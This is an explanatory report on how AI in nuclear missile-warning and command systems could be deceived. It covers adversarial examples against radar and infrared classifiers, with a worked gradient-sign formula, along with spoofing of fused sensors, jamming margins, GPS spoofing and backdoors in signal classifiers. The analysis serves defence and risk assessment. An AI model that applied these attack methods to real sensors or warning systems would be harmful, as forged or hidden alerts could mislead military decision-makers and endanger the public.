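In laboratory tests, researchers have repeatedly made AI models miss real objects or report false ones, including in the kinds of radar and infrared images that armed forces use. Whether this would work against a missile-warning system depends mostly on the attacker's access. An attacker who can edit the data after the sensor has recorded them has a good chance of success. It is much harder to fool the system by changing only what the sensor observes, because a missile launch is extremely hot, moves fast and lasts for minutes, and because a second type of sensor has to confirm it.

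An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often slightly, so that a machine-learning model misreads it. In *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) found this weakness across the neural networks then in wide use and knew of no way to fix it. They concluded that such AI was not mature enough to run nuclear operations without human control. Despite enormous advances in AI since then, experiments from 2026 still show the same weakness.

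### How a tiny change can flip a classifier

The simplest image classifier multiplies the brightness of each pixel by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. In this example, the system reports a missile when the score is above zero. The image has 10,000 pixels, with brightness running from 0 to 1, and the weights have an average size of 0.01, some positive and some negative. An attacker changes every pixel by 0.02, brightening those with positive weights and darkening those with negative ones. Each change adds only 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.0002 to the score on average, but together the 10,000 changes add 2.

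If the image started with a score of *s* = −1, it ends at +1. With the usual conversion from scores to probabilities, the classifier's estimated probability that the image shows a missile rises from 27% to 73%. A person would struggle to see a 2% change in brightness. Reversing the signs allows the same method to hide a real missile.

Random noise of the same size would barely change the score, because the increases and decreases it causes would mostly cancel. If the weights are all about equally large, noise would typically move the score by about 0.02, a hundred times less than the attack. A classifier can therefore pass thousands of tests on noisy images and still fail on an image designed to fool it.

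A neural network is more complicated than a weighted sum, but for very small changes it behaves much like one. In 2014 Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy published a one-step formula that uses this:

*x′* = *x* + *ε* · sign(∇*L*)

Here *x* is the original image, *x′* is the altered one, and *ε* is the size of the change to each pixel (0.02 in the example). *L* is the loss, which measures how wrong the model's answer is. Its gradient, ∇*L*, lists how quickly the loss would rise if each pixel became brighter, and "sign" keeps only whether the loss would rise or fall. The formula therefore brightens or darkens each pixel by *ε*, whichever increases the loss. Training instead adjusts the model's weights to reduce the loss. Stronger attacks take many small steps and recalculate the gradient after each one.

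Osahor and Nasrabadi (2021), in *Deep adversarial attack on target detection systems*, made small digital edits to infrared images that stopped a neural network from detecting targets an expert could still recognise. Czerkawski, Clemente and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness of Deep Neural Networks for Micro-Doppler Radar Classification*, tested two networks that identify targets by how their moving parts shift the frequency of a radar echo. Both networks were "extremely susceptible" to adversarial examples. They were also sensitive to small shifts in the timing of a recording, which could happen without an attacker.

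### Hiding a missile and inventing one

Most research on false and missing objects concerns self-driving cars, many of which use LiDAR, a sensor that maps its surroundings by timing reflected laser pulses. *ATLAS* (2026), a collection of simulated attacks for testing such systems, includes attacks that add false points to the map so that an obstacle seems to appear, and attacks that remove the points belonging to a real object. *Explainability-Aware Frustum Attack* (2026) describes hiding real objects as more dangerous for cars than adding false ones because it is more likely to cause a fatal collision.

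For nuclear warning, a false attack in the sensor data is probably more dangerous than a hidden one. If a real attack were hidden, a country would lose time and perhaps many of its weapons, but it could still retaliate if it had missile submarines at sea. A false attack could lead it to start a nuclear war in response to something that never happened.

Because of the rule of independent confirmation, an attacker who wants to cause a false alert has to deceive both types of sensor. In theory, deceiving only one is enough to prevent an alert, though in practice officers would hardly ignore a strong infrared report just because the radars had not confirmed it.

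Hiding a large attack is also difficult because the classifier has to miss every missile. If a trick hides each missile 90% of the time and the results are independent, the chance of hiding ten missiles is about 35%, and the chance of hiding a hundred is about 1 in 38,000. However, the results might not be independent. If the missiles are all of one type and the classifier has a blind spot for that type, it might miss them all.

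### What the attacker has to know

An attacker needs the model itself to calculate the gradient. Researchers call attacks that use the model in this way white-box attacks, and most of the high success rates in the literature come from them.

An attacker without a copy of the model can try probing it by submitting many inputs and watching how the outputs change. *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2025) reports an attack of this kind that needed up to 65% fewer attempts than earlier methods. Probing works well against a commercial model that anyone can query, but a foreign government cannot send test images to a missile-warning centre and read the scores. It could launch test missiles and look for a reaction, but it would get very few results, and they would be ambiguous.

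The other option is to train a substitute on similar data, design the attack against the substitute and hope that it also works on the real model. A nuclear rival would have one advantage, because it has better recordings of its own missiles than anyone else. It would still have to guess how the defender's sensors and software process the missiles' signals, unless it stole a copy of the model.

Some attacks require no knowledge of the model. The LiDAR attacker in *ATLAS* sends laser pulses that corrupt the measurement before any AI receives it. The attacker needs to know only the sensor's scanning pattern, which is publicly available.

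### Editing a file and changing a scene

An attacker needs access to the data somewhere between the sensor and the model to set every pixel exactly, as in the 10,000-pixel example. Without that access, the attacker has to alter a physical object or its surroundings, and the alteration must still work despite distance, weather, changes in viewing angle and the limits of the sensor.

Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, measured part of this gap. Using simulated images taken from above, they designed patterns for the tops of vehicles to defeat a model that marks which pixels belong to a vehicle. When they tailored a separate pattern to each of 24 images and allowed any colours, the attack succeeded on all 24 and removed 47% of the vehicle's pixels outside the pattern from the model's output. A single printable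 pattern for every vehicle, height and position succeeded on 42% of the same images and removed only 3% of the pixels outside the pattern. An intruder who edits files can tailor the change to each image, while someone who decorates a vehicle has to choose one pattern.

Resolution also limits how well the pattern works. Shrestha and colleagues calculate how many cells of the pattern fit across one image pixel as *ρ* = *Rg*/*s*, where *R* is the number of cells across the pattern, *g* is the width of ground that one pixel covers and *s* is the pattern's width, both in metres. For a pattern 256 cells and 2 metres wide, with each pixel covering 5.6 centimetres of ground, *ρ* is about 7, so the sensor averages away the finest detail. Doubling the sensor's distance doubles the width that each pixel covers, and more of the pattern is lost. In their simulation, the success rate fell from 69% at heights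 of 19 to 30 metres to under 4% at 50 to 63 metres.

### Experiments with radar, infrared and overhead images

Four recent experiments used sensors that at least loosely resemble those in military warning and surveillance. Lemeire, Law and colleagues (*SAIPAS*, 2025) attacked a model that identifies vehicles in radar images. Yong, Wang and colleagues (*Unleashing the Representational Power of Fourier Shapes for Attacking Infrared Object Detection*, 2026) tried to hide a person from a thermal camera. Woo and Lee (*Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, 2026) tried to hide cars from a detector viewing them from above. Shrestha and colleagues also printed one of their patterns and photographed it. In all four experiments, the attacker knew the model.

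| Experiment | Data | Model | What the attacker did not know | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lemeire and colleagues | Radar images of military vehicles, with simulated reflectors added | AConvNet, 99.6% accurate without an attack | The direction of the radar | 69.1% of correctly identified images became wrong |
| Yong and colleagues | Thermal video of a person 15 to 45 metres away | YOLOv3 | The exact distance and pose | 31% to 100% success at a threshold of 0.5, and 4% to 11% at 0.1 |
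| Woo and Lee | Outdoor images of real cars from about 40 and 60 metres up | YOLOv3 | The exact view and lighting | The model's confidence fell to between 20% and 75% of normal |
| Shrestha and colleagues | Photographs of toy vehicles, scaled to simulate height | RetinaNet | The exact view and lighting | No successes in 21 trials |

The radar result matters most to military users but has the least physical evidence behind it. Lemeire and colleagues used MSTAR, a standard collection of radar images of military vehicles, and calculated how four small metal reflectors near each vehicle would change its image. Reflectors in random positions fooled the model only 7.4% of the time, so extra clutter does not explain the attack's 69.1% success rate. An arrangement designed against AConvNet also fooled a different network, AlexNet, 76.9% of the time, but most attacks designed on other models were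 less effective against networks they weren't designed for. The tests were all simulated, and the simulation left out shadows and echoes that bounce between a reflector and the vehicle. Lemeire and colleagues say that nobody has physically demonstrated an attack of this kind on imaging radar.

Yong and colleagues tested their attack physically by having a person carry a shape cut from heat-blocking material while walking towards the camera. At a detection threshold of 0.5, the attack succeeded every time beyond 35 metres, 88% of the time between 25 and 35 metres, and only 31% of the time within 25 metres. At a threshold of 0.1, it mostly failed at every distance, because the shape had lowered the model's score for the person without removing the detection.

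The owner of a detector can defeat some hiding attacks by lowering the detection threshold, though this usually causes more false alarms. An attack's success rate is hard to interpret without knowing the threshold. Yong and colleagues found that earlier infrared attacks with success rates above 90% at a threshold of 0.7 could fall below 20% at 0.4.

*AdvDyn* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports higher figures, to which the same caution applies. The team built a panel whose cells can switch how much heat they give off, so its pattern can change with the background. In physical tests, a fixed pattern succeeded 76.55% of the time on average and a switchable one up to 91.55%. Most of the team work at China's National University of Defense Technology, and the paper presents the panel as a way to help military equipment survive on the battlefield. At least one nuclear-armed state is therefore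 supporting research into deceiving infrared AI, though for camouflage on the ground rather than for missiles.

The two overhead experiments seem to disagree. In Woo and Lee's computer tests, the most effective attack was a set of printed strips around the car, which cut the model's confidence by 86% on average. Outdoors, the strips did much worse than a large poster on the roof, probably because small placement errors spoil a pattern that depends on its surroundings. The roof poster still reduced confidence considerably. Woo and Lee's table of outdoor results cites a 2022 study by Du and colleagues, so those measurements may not be new. Lower confidence also doesn't necessarily mean that the model missed the car.

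The 21 failures in the experiment by Shrestha and colleagues do not rule out a true success rate as high as 13.3%, and their simulation had predicted 12.1%. The test also used toys, so it cannot set an upper limit on the success rate for full-size vehicles. Their more useful finding is that, in simulation against ordinary object detectors, the designed pattern did at most 2.6 percentage points better than an undesigned one of the same size. Much of what other studies count as a successful attack may therefore come from covering part of the object.

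### What a warning satellite and a radar measure

All these experiments involved targets metres or kilometres away. An early-warning satellite in geostationary orbit is about 36,000 kilometres up, and from there a burning missile covers a few pixels at most. The satellite records the spot's infrared brightness, how that brightness changes and how the spot moves.

To imitate a missile launch from outside the warning system, an attacker would need a heat source as powerful as a large rocket engine, and it would have to climb through the atmosphere and accelerate for several minutes. A wildfire or an explosion can be very bright, but neither follows the path of a missile. The most practical way to imitate a missile is therefore to launch a rocket. In 1995, Russian warning crews briefly treated a Norwegian research rocket as a possible attack, although Norway had announced the launch in advance.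 A state could try to cause a similar false alarm deliberately, but others could trace the launch back to it.

Hiding the launch would be just as difficult, since nobody can wrap a rocket's exhaust in heat-blocking material. Designers can change the fuel or shorten the engine's burn, but that means building a different missile. The few pixels involved also leave little room for an invisible pattern. In the earlier example, an attacker who controlled ten pixels instead of 10,000 would move the score by 0.002 instead of 2. This comparison overstates the difference somewhat, because a model for tiny targets would give those pixels larger weights and analyze many frames in a row. But the attacker would still have far fewer pixels to alter than in the large, detailed images where this attack works so well.

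Radars measure the distance, direction and speed of an object. Once a missile's engine has stopped, gravity largely determines its path, so a computer can predict the rest of the path from a short stretch of track. A false track would have to obey the same physics for minutes, on every radar that covered that part of the sky. False echoes are an old electronic warfare technique and resemble LiDAR spoofing in principle, but a convincing echo needs the right direction and speed as well as the right delay.

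Research on cars suggests how a physical check can expose false sensor data. In *MirrorGuard* (2026), a mirror made a LiDAR sensor detect a parked car where there was none, and a self-driving vehicle without protection stopped for it. But the recorded phantoms returned only 14% to 17% as much light as the background at the same distance. Software that checked for this difference removed nearly 99% of the false points, and the vehicle did not stop in any of ten drives.

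Missile designers have also used physical deception since the Cold War, equipping missiles with decoys such as light balloons that follow the same path as a warhead in airless space. Saltini and colleagues describe an American missile-defence radar, the AN/TPY-2, that uses algorithms to tell the warhead from the objects around it, and they expect AI to help with this task. Decoys are mainly a problem for missile defence, which has to choose what to shoot at. In a warning system, decoys can make an attack look larger than it is, which might influence how a president responds. But they arrive on real missiles, so they cannot make an attack appear when there is none.

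### Too few real attacks to learn from

Physics makes the sensors hard to deceive. The model that interprets their data is more vulnerable, because nobody has real examples of the missile attacks it is supposed to detect.

Lemeire and colleagues describe a milder version of this problem. Labelled radar images are scarce because they are expensive to collect and armed forces keep many secret. A network trained on little data may learn the peculiarities of its training images instead of the general features of the target. Developers of a missile-warning classifier have data from test launches, but these usually involve one or a few missiles on familiar routes in peacetime. Simulations can add many launches at once and nuclear explosions in the background, but they depend on engineers' assumptions about enemy missiles. Models trained on the same simulator may share the same mistakes.

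In a small test by Shrestha and colleagues, good results in simulation did not show which of two models would work on real images. Their vehicle-marking model had performed well enough for an attack on it to be meaningful on 1,800 of 2,534 simulated images (71%). On ordinary photographs of the toy vehicles, with no adversarial pattern, it met the same standard on only 5 of 24 (21%). The researchers could not tell whether the toys' size or their appearance was the cause. Their object detector, RetinaNet, found the vehicle in 23 of the same 24 photographs.

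*Enhancing Infrared Small Target Detection Robustness with Bi-Level Adversarial Framework* (2023) compared about ten detectors on infrared images in which the target is small and faint, as a distant missile would be. Most of them mistook some clouds for targets. Sunlight on high clouds is also the usual explanation for a Soviet false alarm in 1983, when satellites reported American missiles that did not exist. A classifier trained on enough cloud images should do better than the Soviet software, but only for the kinds of cloud and sunlight that its developers thought to include.

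An enemy might not need adversarial examples if it had a missile the defender had never recorded. A classifier still produces a score for an unfamiliar missile, and it can assign high confidence to the wrong answer. New weapons such as hypersonic gliders, which manoeuvre instead of following a predictable arc, make this a practical concern. A simple brightness check gives some protection, because any missile that can cross an ocean has to burn a lot of fuel and should still be bright enough to detect.

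### When a false input reaches the combined picture

Sensor fusion can catch a false reading or pass it on, depending on how the software combines the reports. Suppose an infrared model and a radar model each produce a score, and the fusion software adds the scores and raises an alert if the total is above 4. A real missile scores 3 on each, for a total of 6. If an attacker creates a false infrared reading that scores 8, while the radar finds nothing and scores −2, the total is also 6 and the system raises an alert. Requiring both scores to be above 2 would have prevented this false alert.

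Designers of real systems face the choice in this invented example. Saltini and colleagues expect AI-driven fusion to reduce false alarms and speed up the confirmation of threats, and it may well do both when nobody is interfering with the sensors. Independent confirmation works like the second rule. A neural network trained to fuse raw data might learn something closer to the first, and its owners could find out only by testing it with deliberately false data from one sensor.

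*Cross-Modal Phantom* (2026) tested a different attack, in which two sensors are falsified in a coordinated way. The researchers inserted false cars and pedestrians into both the camera images and the LiDAR data of a driving dataset, using 200 scenes for each type of object. The model consistently accepted the phantoms as real, with high confidence. Using two sensors is therefore a safeguard only if an attacker cannot make their false data match. To fool a missile-warning system from outside, an attacker would have to fake a rocket's heat and its radar track at the same time. An intruder in a processing centre that receives both data streams might only have to edit two files. Because the experiment inserted its phantoms digitally, it is much better evidence about the threat from an intruder than about an attack from outside.

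### Has anyone tested a real warning model?

None of these experiments used a nuclear warning model, and a public test of one would be surprising. Governments keep the models, the sensor data and the details of the processing secret, and would have good reason to classify a successful attack.

Writers on nuclear risk have mostly relied on scenarios. *AI, Cyberspace, and Nuclear Weapons* (Johnson and Krabill, 2020) gives a fictional example in which a state deceives an enemy's target-recognition system into classifying an airliner as a military target, too quickly for the human supervisors to step in. The paper describes AI's effect on nuclear security as "largely theoretical". Laboratory work since then makes the deception more credible, at least where the attacker can edit the data, but it provides little evidence on whether a false classification could get past every other sensor.

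Researchers could run a more informative public experiment without secret data. They could train a classifier on simulated launches, test it on recordings of civilian space rockets, and compare an attacker who can edit the recordings with one who can change only the rocket. They could then add a second sensor and measure how often the system still accepts a false reading from the first. On present evidence, the attacker who can edit the recordings would probably fool the classifier easily if it used one sensor. With two, the result would depend on whether that attacker could alter the data from both.

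## Can the radio links be jammed or faked?

An attacker with enough power can jam any radio link, but the links that carry American nuclear orders should withstand jammers thousands of times stronger than the signal, because they send very little data over a very wide band. Forging an order on those links is harder still, because crews check codes that an outsider does not have. The AI tools that officials want to add are more vulnerable because many of them need far more data than the best-protected links can carry, and some of that data may come from civil signals that anyone with the right transmitter can imitate.

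### Why distance matters so much

A receiver can recover a signal only if it is strong enough relative to everything else on the same frequencies. Whether jamming works therefore depends on how much power reaches the receiver from the jammer compared with the real transmitter, and received power falls with the square of the distance.

An enemy aircraft 36 kilometres from a ground receiver is 1,000 times closer than a communications satellite 36,000 kilometres away. If both transmit with the same power through similar antennas, the aircraft's signal arrives a million times stronger, because signal strength falls with the square of distance. A dish pointed at the satellite might pick up signals from the side 1,000 times more weakly than those from straight ahead, but the aircraft's jamming signal would still be 1,000 times stronger than the satellite's. Engineers express such ratios in decibels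 (dB), where 3 dB is a factor of about two, 10 dB a factor of ten and 30 dB a factor of 1,000. The dish therefore cuts the jammer's advantage from 60 dB to 30 dB.

A jammer on the ground that attacks the satellite's receiver has no such advantage, because it is about as far from the satellite as the legitimate users are. It needs more power or a bigger dish than they have. The satellite can also use spot beams (Guerrero, 2019, *Resilient Communications for Command and Control of Nuclear Forces*), which pick up signals from only a small area of ground, so a jamming signal from outside that area loses most of its strength. According to Chatham House, the London policy institute, the extremely high frequencies used by the most protected American satellites are harder to jam than ordinary military radio bands. Still, *Project on Nuclear Issues* (Conant, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2017) lists jamming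 of satellite communications among the capabilities that Russia and China either have or are pursuing.

Encryption does not protect a radio link from jamming. *EP for Communications*, a lesson from the US Air Force Academy, explains that encryption hides a message's meaning but leaves the signal just as easy to find and drown out.

### How a weak signal survives a strong jammer

The main defence is to spread the signal over a much wider band than the data need. In one method, direct sequence, the transmitter multiplies each bit of data by a fast code of plus and minus ones, called chips. Take the four-chip code +1, −1, −1, +1. To send a one, the transmitter sends the code itself. If a jammer adds 3 to each chip, the receiver gets 4, 2, 2, 4. The receiver multiplies these by the same code, which gives 4, −2, −2, 4, and adds them up to get 4. The jammer contributes 3 − 3 − 3 + 3, or zero, to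 that total.

A real jammer's contributions cancel only partly. Over *N* chips they add up like random steps, so their total grows roughly with √*N*, while the signal's total grows with *N*. Power depends on the square of these totals, so the signal gains a factor of *N* over the jammer, but only in a receiver that has the code.

In the other common method, frequency hopping, the transmitter and receiver jump together between channels on a schedule computed from a secret key. An attacker who does not know the schedule has to spread the jamming power over all the channels or concentrate it on a few that the link may not be using.

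Either way, the advantage is called processing gain:

*G* = 10 · log₁₀(*W*/*R*)

*W* is the bandwidth in hertz and *R* is the data rate in bits per second. The Academy's lesson gives 10 to 60 dB as the typical range. In its demonstration, a jammer 12 dB (16 times) stronger than the signal made an ordinary link useless. A 64-chip code, which provides about 18 dB, cut the errors to almost none.

The textbook *EW 102* calculates the jamming margin by subtracting the system's losses and the signal-to-noise ratio the receiver needs from the processing gain. For example, a signal spread over 2 gigahertz and carrying 2,400 bits per second has a processing gain of about 59 dB. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Milstar Satellite Communications System* gives that data rate as the maximum for the low-rate channels on Milstar, an older family of protected satellites. Subtracting 10 dB for the signal-to-noise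 ratio and 3 dB for losses leaves 46 dB, so the link could withstand a jammer about 40,000 times stronger than the signal. The aircraft in the earlier example, with its 30 dB advantage, would fall 16 dB short of jamming it.

This calculation is simplified, and governments keep the real margins secret. A jammer that concentrates its power on part of the band can be more effective against some frequency-hopping radios, so designers add error-correcting codes to rebuild lost parts of a message.

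### The price in data

By the same formula, a link with a fixed bandwidth can withstand only a tenth as much jamming if it carries ten times as much data. The table applies the same 2 gigahertz bandwidth and 13 dB of deductions to several data rates. It assumes a 100-character order, at eight bits per character, and a 5-megabyte image.

| Data rate (bits per second) | Strongest jammer the link survives, relative to the signal | Time to send the order | Time to send the image |
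|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 1.3 million times | 11 seconds | 6 days |
| 2,400 | 40,000 times | 0.3 seconds | 4.6 hours |
| 19,200 | 5,200 times | 0.04 seconds | 35 minutes |
| 1.5 million | 67 times | Under 0.001 seconds | 27 seconds |
| 8 million | 13 times | Under 0.001 seconds | 5 seconds |

These are real operating rates, but the jamming figures are only illustrative. Guerrero reports that American strategic links must carry 19,200 bits per second in normal conditions and 75 under stress. Milstar's faster channels reach 1.5 million bits per second. Its successor, AEHF, carries between 75 and about 8 million, according to the U.S. Space Force's *Advanced Extremely High Frequency (AEHF) System*.

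The slowest of these links can easily carry a launch order, but not the data needed by most of the AI that officials have described. Software that combines hundreds of sensor feeds, or drafts options from fresh surveillance images, needs millions of bits per second. Fixed sites can exchange this data by cable, which radio jammers cannot reach. Airborne command posts and remote sensors have to use radio, and the satellites with the most capacity have generally had the least protection. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Advanced Extremely High Frequency Satellite System* describes plans to put a jam-resistant waveform on the military's wideband satellites first and on commercial ones later.

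Guerrero describes the American system as two layers, a "thick line" for daily business and crisis management and a "thin line" that has to work through a nuclear war. AI tools that depend on large data feeds belong to the thick line. In a serious attack, these tools would probably lose much of their input while the links that carry orders still worked, and a president who had come to rely on the tools would have to decide without their help. Software that kept producing assessments from old or partial data without a warning would be worse than software that stopped.

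One way around the problem is to run the AI at the sensor and transmit only its result. A report of 200 bits, enough for the missile type, a position and a confidence score, takes under three seconds at 75 bits per second. But the people who receive it cannot check the raw data, so they have to rely on a model whose input an enemy may have manipulated.

### Radios that adapt and jammers that predict

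A radio that senses interference can avoid the worst-affected channels. Guerrero recommended such radios for NC3, partly because nuclear explosions disturb the atmosphere and can black out some bands for hours or days. A sensing radio could find the frequencies that had recovered. He noted two unsolved problems. Radios that have lost contact may each measure different interference and fail to agree on a channel, and a radio that broadcasts to find its partners reveals its presence.

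Radios can use machine learning to choose channels. In *How to Combat Reactive and Dynamic Jamming Attacks with Reinforcement Learning*, Sagduyu, Erpek and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error from a reward, to counter a jammer that detects a transmission and then attacks it. The transmitter and receiver learned to change power, channel and modulation (the way a radio wave varies to carry data). They started with no information about the jammer's methods and maintained high data rates as those methods changed.

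A jammer that reacts to the signals it detects is limited by the speed of light, and better AI cannot remove that limit. If a radio stays on each channel for 100 microseconds, its signal travels 30 kilometres in that time. When the path from the transmitter to the jammer and on to the receiver is more than 30 kilometres longer than the direct path, the jamming arrives after the radio has changed channels.

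A jammer can instead try to predict the next channel. Grekhov, Kharchenko and Kondratiuk (2026), in *Deep Q-Network Based Resilient Drone Communication*, trained a drone's radio against a jammer that recorded which channel tended to follow which. The radio learned to choose uniformly at random among its 16 channels. A jammer that can block one channel at a time then succeeds on average once in 16 attempts, however good its predictions are. A hopping schedule based on a secret key already provides roughly the same protection.

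A radio that hops between channels at random spends some of its time on bad ones, but one that favours good channels is easier to predict. If there are ten channels and a jammer can block two at once, a radio that hops at random is jammed 20% of the time. A radio that uses its best channel half the time and the others equally is jammed about 56% of the time if the jammer always blocks the best channel and one other.

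*Model-Adaptive and Risk-Constrained Frequency Hopping Against Predictive Jammers* (Chen and Zhou, 2026) describes software designed to manage this trade-off. The software combines two models, one that learns a single rule for all conditions and one that learns separate rules for different conditions, and shifts weight between them as results come in. It can also cap the probability of hitting a jammed channel at each step. In numerical experiments, it captured 95.5% of the benefit of separate rules when conditions changed visibly. In a test where separate rules hurt performance, it avoided 77.7% of the harm. However, Chen and Zhou let the radio see how likely the jammer was to attack each channel before the radio chose one, and a real enemy would not provide that information.

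AI gives a jammer little help against the links that carry launch orders, as long as the frequency-hopping schedule depends on a good secret key. It could help more against ordinary military and commercial radios that adapt to their surroundings and transmit in predictable patterns. AI tools that need a lot of data are more likely to depend on those radios.

The message-routing AI that Major General Neuman wants would act on reports about the state of the network, so false reports could also mislead it. *Black-Box Evasion Attacks on Data-Driven Open RAN Apps* (Gajjar, Khoja and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on a comparable civilian system, an experimental 4G and 5G network managed by apps that outside companies can supply. The researchers targeted an app that classifies radio interference. They trained a substitute model on the app's inputs and decisions, then used it to design false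 data that would fool the app. The network's controllers act within 10 milliseconds to a second, so the researchers prepared one alteration in advance that worked on many different inputs.

The attack did about as well as earlier ones that required full knowledge of the model, and two standard defences did not stop it. However, the attacker needed access to the network's internal data, which they could not get just by using a transmitter outside the network. In a nuclear network, an intruder with that access might make a clear route look jammed or hide jamming that is taking place.

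### Deceiving the software that identifies signals

Armed forces listen to radio signals to work out who is transmitting and with what equipment. A signal's modulation is a useful clue, and neural networks can recognise it. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep-Learning Based Radio Signal Classification* (Sadeghi and Larsson, 2018) was among the first papers to show that it is easy to make such a network misidentify a signal's modulation.

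In tests on a public collection of 220,000 simulated signals with 11 kinds of modulation, adding a specially designed signal about as strong as the background noise made a neural network misidentify the modulation every time. A single pattern designed to work on any signal halved the network's accuracy with a tenth of the signal's power. A pattern designed on a different network and added with the wrong timing worked almost as well. Random noise of the same power did much less harm.

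That experiment took place entirely in software. Real transmission adds echoes, timing errors and equipment imperfections, and for years few researchers tested whether these attacks would still work under those conditions. Gazit, Itzhakev and colleagues tested this in *Real-World Adversarial Attacks on RF-Based Drone Detectors* (2025), using detectors that find drones by their radio signals. The detectors turn the signals into pictures of frequency against time and search the pictures with image-recognition models. The researchers broadcast a short pattern in a loop from a separate transmitter, aiming for about a tenth of the strength of the drone's own signal.

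The attack raised the share of the target drone's signals that five detectors missed from between 0.2% and 9.6% to between 71.5% and 100%, at distances of 3, 5 and 7 metres. The detectors missed at most 18.3% of signals from three other drones, so they would have appeared to an operator to be working. The attackers had trained the attack pattern on substitutes for all five detectors, using separate data, and did not need the detectors' parameters.

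The result has limits. The drones sat idle in an office, a few metres from the antenna, and the target stayed on one channel. Conditions would be much harder for a hostile transmitter kilometres from a military receiver. In the digital tests, two of the five detectors still scored about 0.9 out of 1 for finding a different drone, the Mavic Pro, despite patterns designed to hide it.

Other work suggests that attacks can be much less successful under realistic limits. *Towards Trustworthy Wi-Fi CSI-based Sensing* (2025) examines systems that recognise people's activities from the way their bodies disturb Wi-Fi signals. When the researchers put realistic limits on the attacks, the success rate fell from 72% to 21% on one dataset and from 59% to 30% on another.

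There is less public evidence about military radar. *Bridging Digital Deception and Physical Fidelity* (2026) describes an attack on AI-driven radars and tests it on 1,000 signals from ten kinds of jamming. The signals are simulated because real engagement data are classified.

An attacker in the supply chain might not need to design a new signal for each attack. *Physical Backdoor Attack Against Deep Learning-Based Modulation Classification* (2026) describes an attack that hides a behaviour in the model during training. Small distortions from a transmitter's hardware later trigger it. In tests reported in *On the Vulnerability of Deep Automatic Modulation Classifiers to Explainable Backdoor Threats* (2026), corrupted models remained as accurate as before on ordinary signals at every noise level, so routine accuracy tests would not expose them.

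None of these attacks changes a launch order, because a crew does not use a classifier to decide whether an order is genuine. They matter more for intelligence. In a crisis, if software traced jamming to the wrong country's equipment, leaders might blame that country.

### Satellite navigation and the importance of time

GPS and similar systems are unusually easy to interfere with because their signals are so weak. The signals reach the ground weaker than a receiver's own electronic noise, and the receiver recovers them only by matching them to a known code. The code for civil signals is public, so a spoofer can generate matching signals with false contents and transmit them a little more strongly than the real ones.

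A receiver works out its distance from each satellite from the time the signal took to arrive. Its own clock is not perfect, so for each satellite it measures

*ρ* = *d* + *c* · *b*

where *d* is the true distance, *c* is the speed of light and *b* is the error of the receiver's clock. It has four unknowns, three for its position and one for *b*, and needs at least four satellites to solve for them. The result is an accurate time as well as a position. A clock error of one microsecond is equivalent to 300 metres.

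If a spoofer adds the same delay to every satellite's signal, the receiver attributes all of it to its clock error, *b*. Its clock becomes wrong but its position stays correct, so an operator looking at a map would notice nothing. The wrong time could still do serious damage. Two frequency-hopping radios that change channel every 100 microseconds will be ten channel changes out of step if one clock is a millisecond off. Sensor fusion also depends on time. A missile at 7 kilometres per second moves 70 metres in a hundredth of a second, so with a large enough clock error, software might fail to match two accurate tracks of the same missile. Important sites can protect themselves with atomic clocks, which keep good time without satellites and make a sudden jump obvious, though a slow drift is harder to notice.

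Interference with civil navigation has become routine near several conflicts, though the totals depend heavily on how it is counted. EconoTimes' *GPS Interference Raises Civilian Flight Risks as Spectrum Contest Grows* reports that the International Civil Aviation Organization recorded 36,253 events between January 2023 and September 2024, or about 1,700 a month. It also cites a separate working group's estimate of 41,000 spoofed flights in a single month.

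Reports from 2026 show that the problem has continued. BNN's *GPS signāla traucējumi Latvijas gaisa telpā saglabājas augstā līmenī* (2026) describes hundreds of GPS disruptions in Latvian airspace. Noëth's *Dozens of aircraft affected by suspected GPS jamming over The Netherlands* (2026) reports that suspected jamming affected dozens of aircraft over and near the Netherlands on 9 November.

Most affected flights land safely because pilots and controllers have other ways to navigate. In *Safe Flight Operations in a more fragmented and conflicted world*, a presentation for the airlines' trade association, Careen lists satellite interference among the industry's growing pressures but counts only eight fatal accidents from all causes in 38.7 million flights in 2025. But Iowa Public Radio's *How GPS jamming and drones are creating new threats for civilian aviation* (2026) reports that a medical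 plane crashed into mountains in New Mexico at night after an American military jamming exercise knocked out its GPS.

These incidents involve civil receivers and provide little evidence of how nuclear forces would fare. American military receivers can use encrypted GPS signals, whose codes depend on a secret key. A spoofer without the key cannot generate these signals, although it can record real ones and rebroadcast them late, and a strong enough jammer can still drown them out. Some nuclear weapons do not need GPS. According to Chatham House, experts believe the Trident missiles on British submarines navigate using internal motion sensors and star sightings.

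The civil signals could still affect an AI system that combines military and commercial data. Airliners broadcast positions that they usually get from satellite navigation, so an airliner that picks up fake navigation signals broadcasts the wrong position. Software that accepted these broadcasts would plot the aircraft in the wrong place, even if nobody had broken into its network. Radar should expose the error if the software gives radar data enough weight.

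### Why a forged order is harder than a forged sensor reading

A sensor has to accept whatever heat, light or radio waves reach it, and those signals carry no proof that they come from a missile. But the recipient of an order can require proof that it is genuine, because the sender is on the same side and the two can share a secret in advance.

Message authentication lets a recipient check that a message is genuine. In a typical digital version, the sender and the recipient share a secret key *k*. The sender uses a published mathematical function to compute a short tag, *t* = *F*(*k*, *m*), from the key and the message *m*, then sends *m* and *t* together. The recipient repeats the calculation and rejects the message if the tags differ. With a well-designed function and a 64-bit tag, an attacker without the key has a one in 2⁶⁴ chance of guessing the tag, or about one in 18 billion billion.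 The exact American procedure is secret, but the sealed codes held by missile and submarine crews serve the same purpose.

Adversarial examples do not help an attacker get past a check of a message's authentication tag, because the check has no gradually changing score to exploit. With a good authentication function, a tag that is wrong by one bit is rejected just like a random one, and changing one letter of the message produces an unrelated tag.

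Encryption alone does not stop an attacker from altering a message. With some ciphers, flipping one bit of the encrypted message flips the same bit of the decrypted text, so an attacker who knew the format could change a digit without being able to read it. Authentication would catch the change. It also has to guard against replay, in which an attacker records a genuine order, perhaps from an exercise, and retransmits it later. Senders prevent this by including a time or serial number, or by using each code only once.

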